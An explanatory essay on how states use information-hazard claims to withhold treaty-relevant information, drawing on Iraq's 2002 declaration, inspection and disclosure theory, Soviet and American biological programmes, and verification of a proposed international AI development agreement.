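# Information-hazard claims as a pretext for withholding treaty-relevant information

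## What is an information-hazard claim, and when is it a pretext?

In December 2002 the ten elected members of the United Nations Security Council received an edited, 3,000-page version of Iraq's 12,000-page declaration on its weapons programmes. Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman for the UN inspectors, said the edited copies left out sensitive material, such as information that could help someone develop a nuclear programme (RFE/RL, 2002).

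Buchanan's explanation is an example of an information-hazard claim (hazard claim for short), which is a party's statement that it is withholding information because disclosure would be dangerous. Such claims come up under agreements between states to limit a weapon or technology. States need to check one another's compliance, so many of these agreements oblige each state to share information about its sites, materials and activities. Some of that information would help an outsider build what the agreement restricts. A state that withholds it may be protecting everyone or hiding a violation, and outsiders often can't tell which. The claim is a pretext if the stated danger is not the real reason for withholding.

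### Hazards, military secrets and trade secrets

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition excludes false declarations, which can also do a lot of damage but are a problem of lying, remedied by disclosing the truth.

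Information can be hazardous at different levels of detail. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no specifics. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and a demonstration that it is possible also helps. Bostrom adds the attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to the dangerous ones. Clumsy suppression can have this effect, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

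These differences determine how much a censor needs to cut. With a data hazard, the censor can remove the sequence and keep the sentence naming the pathogen the laboratory worked on, but with an idea hazard, that sentence may itself be dangerous. A state that claims an idea hazard is therefore asking to withhold more, which leaves readers with less information to judge the claim.

Bostrom's category of information hazards includes military secrecy (an "enemy hazard", where an opponent grows stronger by learning something), commercial secrecy (an "intellectual property hazard") and even embarrassment. Nearly every secret qualifies, so the category is too wide to be much use in a treaty dispute. But his paper also draws the distinction a treaty needs, between risks that depend on a particular rivalry and risks from a technology that would probably cause severe accidents or that a wide range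 of individuals, groups or states could abuse. In arms control, a hazard claim in the strict sense is about a technology that poses the second kind of risk.

A rough way to tell the claims apart is to ask who would be harmed if the information got out. If the thickness of a tank's armour leaks, the tank's owner is worse off and its rivals benefit. If a chemical firm's process leaks, the firm loses money. If a cheap method for making nerve agent leaks, almost every government is worse off, including the rivals of the state that held it. The other parties to a treaty therefore share an interest in keeping a genuine hazard from spreading, but not in keeping one another's armour secret. Bostrom calls the line "somewhat vague", and some technologies fall on both sides of it, such as a warhead design, which is both a military secret and a recipe for a weapon.

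Legal texts tend to list different grounds for withholding information together. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 is the standard text under which states give wider access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear activity. A single sentence of Article 7 allows limits on access for three purposes: to stop the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercially sensitive information (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Similarly, in American classification law, *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009) lists both military plans and the development of weapons of mass destruction among the subjects that officials may classify. Officials must mark each document with the category that applies, but someone who knows only that a page is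 classified cannot tell which kind of secret it contains.

This mixing helps a party with a weak case, because it is much easier to tell diplomats that information is being kept from terrorists than to tell them it is being kept from the diplomats themselves.

### Where information goes missing, and who misses it

A state can withhold treaty information at three stages. The first is the declaration, its formal account of what it has. Under the Model Additional Protocol, a state describes each building on each nuclear site, supplies a map, lists the fuel-cycle research it funds even where no nuclear material is involved, and sets out its general plans for the next ten years. A gap here is probably the most damaging, because inspectors may never ask about a building they have not heard of. The second stage is the inspection, where the host can close a room or cover a machine, either by refusing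 access outright or under agreed limits known as managed access. The third is the report, when the people who gathered findings or documents pass them on. The cuts of December 2002 happened at this stage, when the inspectors had Iraq's full text but most of the Council did not.

Who the information is withheld from matters just as much. The three audiences are the public, the other parties to the agreement, and the inspectorate, which is the body or team that checks the declarations.

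A hazard claim is strongest as a reason for withholding information from the public, because publication reaches everyone who might misuse the material and is irreversible.

Whether an information-hazard claim holds against other parties depends on who they are. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear-armed, were to receive unedited copies of Iraq's declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. A state that already builds bombs would learn little from a bomb design, but another member might learn a great deal. However, members who don't receive the full text also lose the ability to judge the declaration for themselves. Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, said he had attended a closed Council meeting on the declaration without participating, because the ten elected members had not received the full text and so could not evaluate it,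 according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002).

Inspectors are a much smaller audience than the public, and the state knows who they are. Under the Model Additional Protocol, a state has three months to reject any individual inspector whom the IAEA proposes. The IAEA must maintain a "stringent regime" for confidential information, with rules on staff employment and procedures for breaches. Any limits on access must still let the IAEA do what is necessary to provide credible assurance that a location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The danger of the information spreading is therefore not a sufficient reason to withhold it from inspectors. The state also has to argue that it would spread from them, for example because one of them is a spy or their computers are easy to break into. That could well be true, but it is a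 claim about personnel and security rather than physics or biology, and it needs its own evidence.

Unlike an information-hazard claim, a claim of military secrecy can be as strong against inspectors as against anyone else, because inspectors are mostly foreigners and some may come from the country the secret is meant to be kept from. This is the practical reason for separating the grounds for secrecy. A state that claims material would endanger the world, and then refuses to show it even to a handful of vetted inspectors, is either making a claim about leaks that it has not spelled out or relying on some other kind of secrecy.

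### A working test for pretext

Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but he also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Scepticism alone does not separate good claims from bad ones, so it helps to ask separately whether the danger is real and whether it is the reason for withholding the information.

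Take an invented case. A treaty inspectorate asks for the notebooks of a laboratory that a state has declared as a vaccine centre. The state refuses, on the ground that the notebooks explain how to make a virus spread more easily between people. There are three possibilities:

- **The danger is real and is the reason.** The notebooks do contain the method, which the staff came across during vaccine work, and the state would have kept them from anyone.
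- **The danger is real but something else is the reason.** The notebooks contain the method, and they also show that the army ordered it.
- **There is no danger.** The notebooks contain routine growth measurements.

The last possibility covers both pretexts and sincere mistakes. One would usually suspect a pretext, but a nervous official may sincerely believe that harmless measurements are dangerous. The distinction makes little difference to the inspectorate, since the notebooks should be handed over either way.

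*Executive Order 13526* still sets the American classification rules, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees classification. The order addresses danger and motive separately. It requires the official who classifies something to be able to "identify or describe the damage" that disclosure would do, and it forbids classifying information in order to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The order binds no other country, but it is a useful model because it treats a bad motive as a defect in its own right. The prohibition does not spell out what should happen to a page that would do real damage if disclosed but that an official classified in order to hide a crime.

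That page is the hard case, for a couple of reasons.

A competent biologist who reads the withheld notebooks can tell whether the danger is real, but not whether it is why the state withheld them. The biologist will confirm the danger whether the state is honest or cheating. That finding tends to sound like an acquittal because it shows that the state told the truth about the danger. To establish the reason, an investigator has to ask whether the state would have withheld the same page from the same audience if the page had held the same danger and nothing else worth hiding. The notebooks alone are unlikely to settle that, so the investigator has to look at conduct, such as whether the state withheld more than the dangerous passage, or whether it raised the hazard before anyone asked awkward questions. (The Model Additional Protocol lets a state name in advance the places where it may want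 managed access, which at least puts a date on the concern.) Such signs are suggestive at best. Motives can also be mixed, and the officials concerned may not be able to say which one moved them.

The second reason is that secrecy and disclosure can both fail. A state should keep its secret if the claim is honest and disclose it if there is no danger. But when the danger is real and the motive is guilty, disclosure spreads the method and secrecy hides the violation. The remaining option is to show the information to someone who can be trusted with the method and have them report on the violation. This only works if the violation can be described without revealing the method, which is sometimes impossible.

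### Why AI sharpens the problem

In nuclear safeguards, evidence about treaty compliance can often be shared without revealing hazardous information, because much of it is a quantity of metal. Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material recorded in a facility's books with the amount physically present, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Eight kilograms of missing plutonium is alarming, but publishing that figure wouldn't teach anyone how to build a bomb.

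Evidence about *know-how* can itself be hazardous. The IAEA cut passages from Iraq's declaration that included descriptions of its attempts to develop nuclear weapons technology, according to the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* (2002). The same descriptions were both evidence about Iraq's past programme and hints for any other country trying to develop nuclear weapons.

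An agreement to limit AI could run into this problem constantly because of what it would prohibit. The most detailed draft to hand is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

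Developers can improve AI systems either by using more computation for training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers, or by finding better training methods. The draft restricts both. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.

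The ban on research is needed because a cap on computation alone would not keep limiting what models can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and in a little over four years it would fall below 10²², the threshold for reporting. A single idea can produce much of this reduction at once. The same line of research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

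Suppose an inspectorate suspects a laboratory of developing a forbidden method of this kind. The most direct proof is the code, or a description precise enough to show that the method works. Anyone with that proof and enough chips can repeat the violation. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but a method that makes training more efficient also reduces the amount of scarce hardware a thief would need. Proof of a more serious violation is therefore more dangerous to release. The draft also bans parties from publishing or teaching prohibited research, so an inspectorate that released its evidence in full would be spreading what the parties had promised to contain.

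This problem arises mainly with breaches of the rules on research. An oversized training run, by contrast, leaves traces in chip use and electricity consumption, and inspectors could report those figures about as safely as a weight of plutonium.

Those rules also need exceptions. The draft lets its technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and similar uses, and in some cases these may allow training runs larger than the ban permits. Safety work needs an exemption because Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until, among other things, researchers have a years-long record of success at making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers have to build that record during the halt, so an agreement that banned the work would have no obvious way to end.

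Exempt research is defensive, safety or evaluation work that the agreement allows although it resembles prohibited work. It routinely produces real hazards. Someone testing whether a model can help design a pathogen has to try to make it do so, and a successful test produces a transcript that nobody should publish. A researcher who studies how to detect hidden training runs also learns a good deal about hiding them. Both have honest reasons to black out pages of their reports. A laboratory doing forbidden work under a safety label could black out the same pages and give the same reasons, and an expert who checked would find that the danger was real.

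## What does a refusal to disclose tell the other parties?

The other parties to a treaty usually cannot see the withheld information, so they have to judge by the refusal itself. Political scientists who study arms control have found that states with nothing illegal to hide sometimes refuse inspection. Economists who study sellers and buyers have proved that, under certain conditions, only those with bad news stay silent. Which result applies depends mostly on how much disclosure would harm an innocent party.

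### Why a compliant state might refuse

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals who agreed to stop would both save money. Yet they seldom agree, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could relieve that fear, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that agreements are rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learns how one might attack the base.

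In one model of arms control, a state may arm in secret, and a rival watches it and can respond with war or its own arms build-up. A deal between them has to meet two conditions. Under the *transparency requirement*, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it. Under the *security requirement*, monitoring must not give the rival such a large military advantage that it would rather exploit it than keep the deal.

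For a deal without inspections, the transparency requirement comes down to an inequality:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating. A round of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the state is with the new weapons than it would be after getting caught. The left side is what it expects to lose. S is the surplus that the deal creates, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, and the bracketed term is the probability that the cheating is discovered. That happens if the work succeeds, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know, or if it fails and monitoring detects the attempt, which has probability τ. The factor δ, a number below 1, discounts the future.

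Inspections raise τ, the chance of catching an attempt to cheat. If they had no side effects, some imperfect level of inspection would always be enough for a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But side effects, such as making the inspected state more vulnerable, limit how high τ can go. Suppose monitoring has to catch 60% of attempts to deter cheating, but monitoring that can catch more than 50% makes the inspected state too vulnerable. Then no deal is possible, although both sides would gain from one. If redesigned inspections raise the limit to 70%, any detection rate between 60% and 70% makes a deal possible.

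How bad the trade-off is depends on the weapon and on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb) with a ban on making that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, whereas weapon-making is quick, small-scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases.

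*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, pairs this argument with a related one by Vaynman and Volpe, who trace the trade-off to two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see more by accident. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, but the technology is separate from most other activity, so many states have tolerated close inspection. Satellites had become difficult in both respects by the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can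 also wreck it, and inspecting one could expose much of its owner's other military and commercial technology. American and Soviet negotiators tried several times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed.

AI also does badly on both properties. Civilian and military systems use much the same chips and methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts model weights, algorithms and user data among the industry's highly sensitive information. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It considers an agreement limited to superintelligence more promising, because it argues that racing to build one is self-defeating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that expects to be worse off even if it wins the race has a small G, so weaker monitoring would deter it, but this only helps if governments believe the argument.

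### How the theory fares against history

Coe and Vaynman predict that states will sign deals without inspections where they can watch each other well enough by their own means, accept inspections where these are both necessary and safe, and sign nothing where inspections are necessary but unsafe. They checked this against three sets of negotiations over arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

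Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so tracking their output would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections. Its Admiralty wrote privately in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Officials also worried that if France saw the empty stores, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Britain was hiding weakness, so an outsider who took its refusal as a sign of secret rearmament would have been wrong.

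Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, which by then let each side check the other's missiles well enough without on-site inspections. Satellites could not track smaller missiles on mobile launchers, so a treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. In the first round of talks (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because of what Soviet inspectors might learn about American technology.

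In the second round (1985–87) the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military's objections had more to do with covering up excess and incompetence than with protecting the country. The two sides signed a treaty with inspections.

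The most consequential misreading of a refusal was in Iraq. The country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive UN inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The fear was reasonable, as the United States was supporting his domestic opponents. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts had pointed out this other explanation.

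This evidence is strongest on motives. Much of it comes from internal British documents and recordings of Saddam's meetings, and officials have less reason to invent a security concern when talking among themselves than when addressing inspectors. The evidence is weaker on whether the trade-off decided each outcome, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and it is hard to judge how severe a trade-off was without being swayed by whether a deal followed. Their argument that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off also assumes that the United States would have left a disarmed Saddam in power, which is far from obvious given how hard it was trying to remove him.

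### Why silence can still be bad news

The American officials were drawing an adverse inference, which means treating an unexplained refusal to disclose as evidence against the party that refuses. Economists have worked out when that inference is sound.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, can label the box for free, and cannot get away with lying because the buyer can count the apples later. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers can therefore infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to disclose that number. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to zero, so buyers end up assuming that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six"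 holds exactly six.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" towards anything withheld, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The proof requires that communication be free and that the buyer can detect when something is missing. The result therefore fits redactions and refusals, which treaty inspectors can see, much better than omissions they can't see, such as a building that a state left off its declaration.

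A refusal to disclose proves cheating only if disclosure is free and safe, because then every compliant party would open its notebooks. Suppose that in Grossman's example every number of apples is equally likely, and labelling the box costs the seller the value of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then stay silent, and buyers pay for ten, the average among silent sellers. A seller with exactly 20 nets the value of ten either way. If labelling costs the value of 30 apples, sellers with fewer than 60 stay silent. If it costs the value of 50 or more, no seller gains by labelling, and buyers learn nothing from an unlabelled box.

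The standard disclosure model is about a company manager deciding whether to release information that will move the share price. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu explains that the manager discloses the information only if it is more favorable than a certain threshold, and that this threshold falls as the cost of disclosure falls.

Treaty parties have a harder problem than Grossman's buyers because they don't know what disclosure would cost the party that refuses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models a cost that only the discloser observes and that may depend on the underlying facts. For hazard claims, the cost often would depend on the facts, because proof of a forbidden training method is itself dangerous to release.

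Unravelling may also be undesirable when the information is dangerous. In Grossman's model, buyers benefit when sellers reveal everything, but the harm from releasing hazardous information falls largely on people outside the treaty dispute. If parties treat every refusal to disclose as evidence of guilt, an innocent laboratory might clear its name by disclosing information it should have kept secret.

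Coe and Vaynman build a version of the economists' logic into their model. They assume that a state would already have revealed any information whose disclosure would help it, so monitoring can only expose information that would hurt it. On that view, a refusal shows that disclosure would hurt the party, but not whether it would expose an empty arms depot or an illegal weapon.

People can also be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold information. Senders withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information, at least without repeated feedback. Washington was too suspicious of Iraq's refusals, so greater scepticism is not a safe general rule.

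### Putting numbers on a refusal

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of parties cheat, and that 80% of cheats and 30% of compliant parties refuse to disclose. Out of 1,000 parties, 80 of the 100 cheats and 270 of the 900 compliant parties would refuse. Cheats would therefore account for 80 of the 350 refusals, or about 23%. A refusal more than doubles the probability that a party is cheating, but more than three-quarters of the parties that refuse are compliant.

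Suppose instead that every party has a safe way to show compliance, such as the missile sensor, and that only 5% of compliant parties still refuse. They account for 45 refusals and the cheats for 80, as before. A refusal now raises the probability of cheating to 64% (80 out of 125). Although the cheats behave as they did before, refusal is much stronger evidence of cheating because compliant parties have lost most of their reasons to refuse.

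How much a refusal reveals depends on the ratio of the two refusal rates. In the first case a cheat is 2.7 times as likely to refuse as a compliant party, and in the second 16 times. If both were equally likely to refuse, a refusal would not be evidence either way, however suspicious it looked. Iraq may have been close to this, since Saddam had good reason to keep foreigners out of his palaces whether or not he had weapons.

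States can make disclosure safer in several ways. The missile sensor limited what inspectors learned. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, which would expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complied. They add that a state might doubt the third party's impartiality or fear that a rival's spies would infiltrate it, and would then still have an honest reason to refuse.

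### What if cheats accept the alternative too?

Cheats can do this arithmetic too, and may refuse less often because refusing looks bad. Suppose the share of cheats who refuse falls from 80% to 20%. Cheats then make 20 refusals and compliant parties make 45, so the probability that a party that refuses is cheating is only 31%. If cheats refused as rarely as compliant parties, that probability would be 10%, the same as before the refusal.

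This need not be a failure if the alternative check catches cheats. Suppose it never accuses an innocent party. If it detects 90% of cheats, it would catch 72 of the 80 who now accept it and miss eight, so fewer than 1% of the parties that pass would be cheats. If it detects only 10%, it would miss 72, and nearly 8% of the parties that pass would be cheats. The inspectorate would then have learned very little, and those 72 cheats would have a clean result.

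Grossman's work on warranties has a similar structure. When sellers cannot cheaply prove how well they built a car, they can offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers can infer that anyone who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them. In his model, both good and bad sellers end up offering the full warranty. The buyer doesn't mind, because the seller pays if the car breaks down. Nobody can compensate a state in that way after its rival has built a secret weapon, so a safe alternative in a treaty has to detect cheating.

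Safety and detection can also conflict, since a check that reveals less information may miss some violations. American negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the plan that included the missile sensor, but they accepted the plan because they thought it would catch enough.

Another problem is that nobody knows the true rates. The table shows the probability that a refusing party is a cheat under different starting assumptions, with 80% of cheats refusing in every case.

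| Share of parties that cheat | If 30% of compliant parties refuse | If 5% of compliant parties refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 30% | 53% | 87% |

Parties that disagree about how common cheating is will also disagree about how much a refusal proves, but they can still agree that refusing a safe alternative is stronger evidence of cheating than refusing a risky one, because that holds in every row. If cheating is rare, as in the top row, even a party that refuses the safe alternative is probably innocent, so a closer look is easier to justify than a penalty.

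The refusal rate among compliant parties is the number most likely to mislead. An inspectorate could estimate it from parties whose compliance it has confirmed by other means, but the average may be badly wrong for a particular government. Few governments had as much to fear from inspectors as Saddam Hussein's, so knowing how often a typical compliant state refuses would not have helped anyone interpret his refusals.

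## How has secret defensive research escaped declaration?

A state can avoid having to refuse requests for information about a laboratory by leaving it off its declaration. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, is especially vulnerable to such omissions because it permits defensive work, has no inspectorate and relies on voluntary declarations. The Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme behind civilian institutes. The United States did not declare three projects that it called defensive, although some of its own officials thought one of them was illegal.

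### What the convention bans and what states declare

Parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons, in the words of a United Nations background paper (2025). *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker, 2004) quotes the two parts of Article I that define the ban. The first covers germs and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

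The drafters chose a test of purpose because new technology would have made a list of banned germs out of date. The drawback is that the same flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal, depending on whether its holder is testing a vaccine or filling a bomb. Quantity gives some indication of purpose, since nobody needs tonnes of anthrax to test a vaccine, but Article I sets no figures. It also leaves research off the list of banned activities, and the convention does not define defensive research. Any rule that exempts work because of its purpose, as an AI agreement would for safety research, has this weakness.

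Review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years, introduced annual declarations in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. These "confidence-building measures" bind states politically but not legally, and no inspectorate checks what states declare. One form covers whether a state has a biological defence programme and, if so, its aims, funding and sites. Another covers offensive and defensive research since 1946.

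Many states submit no return at all. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The convention had 189 parties by then, so about four in ten submitted nothing even in 2024, the best of those years. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also reports doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. Few people analyse them, and many are not public.

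### The Soviet programme

Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973 as a civilian cover for developing and producing biological weapons. Kelly, a British government microbiologist, was the only person who took part in all the visits that Britain, the United States and Russia later made to one another's sites. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) report in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and that Moscow insisted the work was defensive.

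Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a plant at Sverdlovsk. Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in Biopreparat, provided the evidence that persuaded their leaders when he defected to Britain ten years later. On 15 May 1990 the British and American governments formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Biopreparat helped write the reply, and Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its deputy directors, took the text to the Foreign Ministry. The deputy minister told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation on the programme's history by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The presentation notes that Alibekov's book, published after he too had defected, gives the remark as "A lie from beginning to end."

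President Gorbachev agreed to let a British-American team visit Biopreparat sites. The governments first had to negotiate the length of each visit, the conditions of access, and the team's size and vaccinations, which gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The team visited four institutes in January 1991.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. The stated risk was infection rather than the spread of dangerous knowledge, but the claim worked like an information-hazard claim because visitors could not easily dispute that plague is dangerous. The danger was probably real, but it was not the reason for keeping the visitors out. Kelly calls the grounds "spurious" and says that the hosts applied quarantine restrictions arbitrarily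 during the visits. The governments had also discussed vaccinations in advance, so the hosts had had time to work out how visitors could enter safely.

Elsewhere the hosts relied more on false explanations. Technical staff at Koltsova, in Siberia, admitted to working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them but could not explain why the virus was there. In Leningrad, officials said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibekov, who was on the Soviet side during these visits, later confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the team.

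President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russia submitted the form on past programmes, but Britain and the United States wanted Russia to clarify it. Kelly thought the form required too little, because a state could complete it by accounting for research and development without revealing the scale of what it had built.

That September the three governments signed the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had stopped offensive research and promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for proprietary information. The agreement left access to military sites for later talks, and the British and American teams never got it.

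According to UK Parliament records, British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, all that the agreement entitled them to. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the location, but the Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries and would open the neighbouring premises only if the visitors gave up another site. Even so, the teams found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of the four facilities, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

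The teams did not find what Kelly calls the proverbial "smoking gun". In April 1994 the British and Americans gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia gave nothing in return until October, and then it gave far less than they had expected. The process petered out, ending with a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state, who never replied. Kelly blames Russia's incomplete account and its closed military sites, but also a lack of resolve on all sides. The teams' reports were still classified when he wrote, so the details are hard to check, but Yeltsin's admission and the two defectors support his main finding.

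### Three American projects

A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Miller and colleagues revealed three secret American projects in the New York Times. All three had begun in the 1990s, at least as plans.

The CIA began a project called Clear Vision in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. After failing to obtain one, the CIA had a contractor build a copy, fill it with a harmless substitute, and test how well it spread its contents in different atmospheric conditions. Intelligence officials said the copy lacked a fuse and other parts it would have needed to work as a weapon.

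In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same, and whether such a plant would give off signs that a detector could pick up. The factory produced only harmless substitutes.

The third project, Jefferson, included a plan to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Russian scientists had announced in 1995 that they had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into anthrax, and a 1997 paper described a strain that resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters. American officials asked for a sample but did not receive one, so the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate the strain and test the American vaccine against it. It had not yet done so when the story broke.

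According to Tucker, the United States did not include the projects in its annual declarations. Those declarations were not public at the time, and *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) relied on diplomatic sources for the same point. Tucker adds that officials seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That could explain the omission of Clear Vision but not of Bacchus, which was a Defense Department project.

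### Were they legal, and did they need to be secret?

Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, defended the work on the day of the report. She said that the convention allows purely defensive work with limited quantities of an agent, and that legal reviews had so far found the anthrax plan compliant (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had reached a similar view of the bomblet.

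The bomblet was the hardest of the three to defend, because it fell under the second part of Article I. Tucker sets out the critics' argument that this part is unconditional, and must be, because otherwise a country could cheat by collecting every component of a weapon and calling it defensive research. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," one American official said. The wording leaves some room for dispute, because the ban covers equipment designed "for hostile purposes". The Soviet engineers who designed the bomblet had such purposes, but the CIA said that it did not. Lawyers could also argue about whether a device with missing parts still counts as a bomb.

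Experts on the treaty disagreed about whether it allowed the research. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". Tucker argues that the research also went beyond the government's own 1975 guidance, which permitted studies of vulnerability but did not mention creating new pathogens or ways of weaponising them. No international body has ruled on whether the research violated the treaty.

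The case for secrecy was weaker than the case for legality. Clarke argued that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. That is mostly a claim of military secrecy. Tucker also reports an official concern that terrorists could exploit whatever weaknesses the studies revealed, which is closer to a hazard claim. Either could justify withholding a test result or a design. But when a reporter asked whether the disclosure of the three projects had done harm, Clarke replied that she did not think the level of detail revealed had harmed the programme. Millions of people could by then read what each project was for and roughly what it had built. If that was harmless in a newspaper, it would presumably have been harmless in an annual declaration. (Clarke declined to extend the point to other classified projects.)

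The secrecy also weakened oversight inside the American government. Miller and colleagues found that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada factory, and that nobody at the White House knew the full scope of the projects. Tucker proposes that the United States list all its biodefence work each year, including classified projects, and leave out only the technical details that would help someone build a weapon. In the rare cases that need more secrecy, officials would explain why.

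### Telling the two cases apart

Both governments were doing undeclared work on dangerous weapons and describing it as protective, so the two cases could look alike to an outsider, but the physical evidence differed. The Soviet Union had factories and weapons-filling lines on a scale that no vaccine programme could explain. The Americans had an incomplete bomblet, a small plant that made no pathogens and a plan for a strain they had not yet produced. Those facts make the American account far more believable, although they don't settle whether the bomblet was legal. Other countries learned them from defectors, site visits and journalists, and the declarations would not have revealed them.

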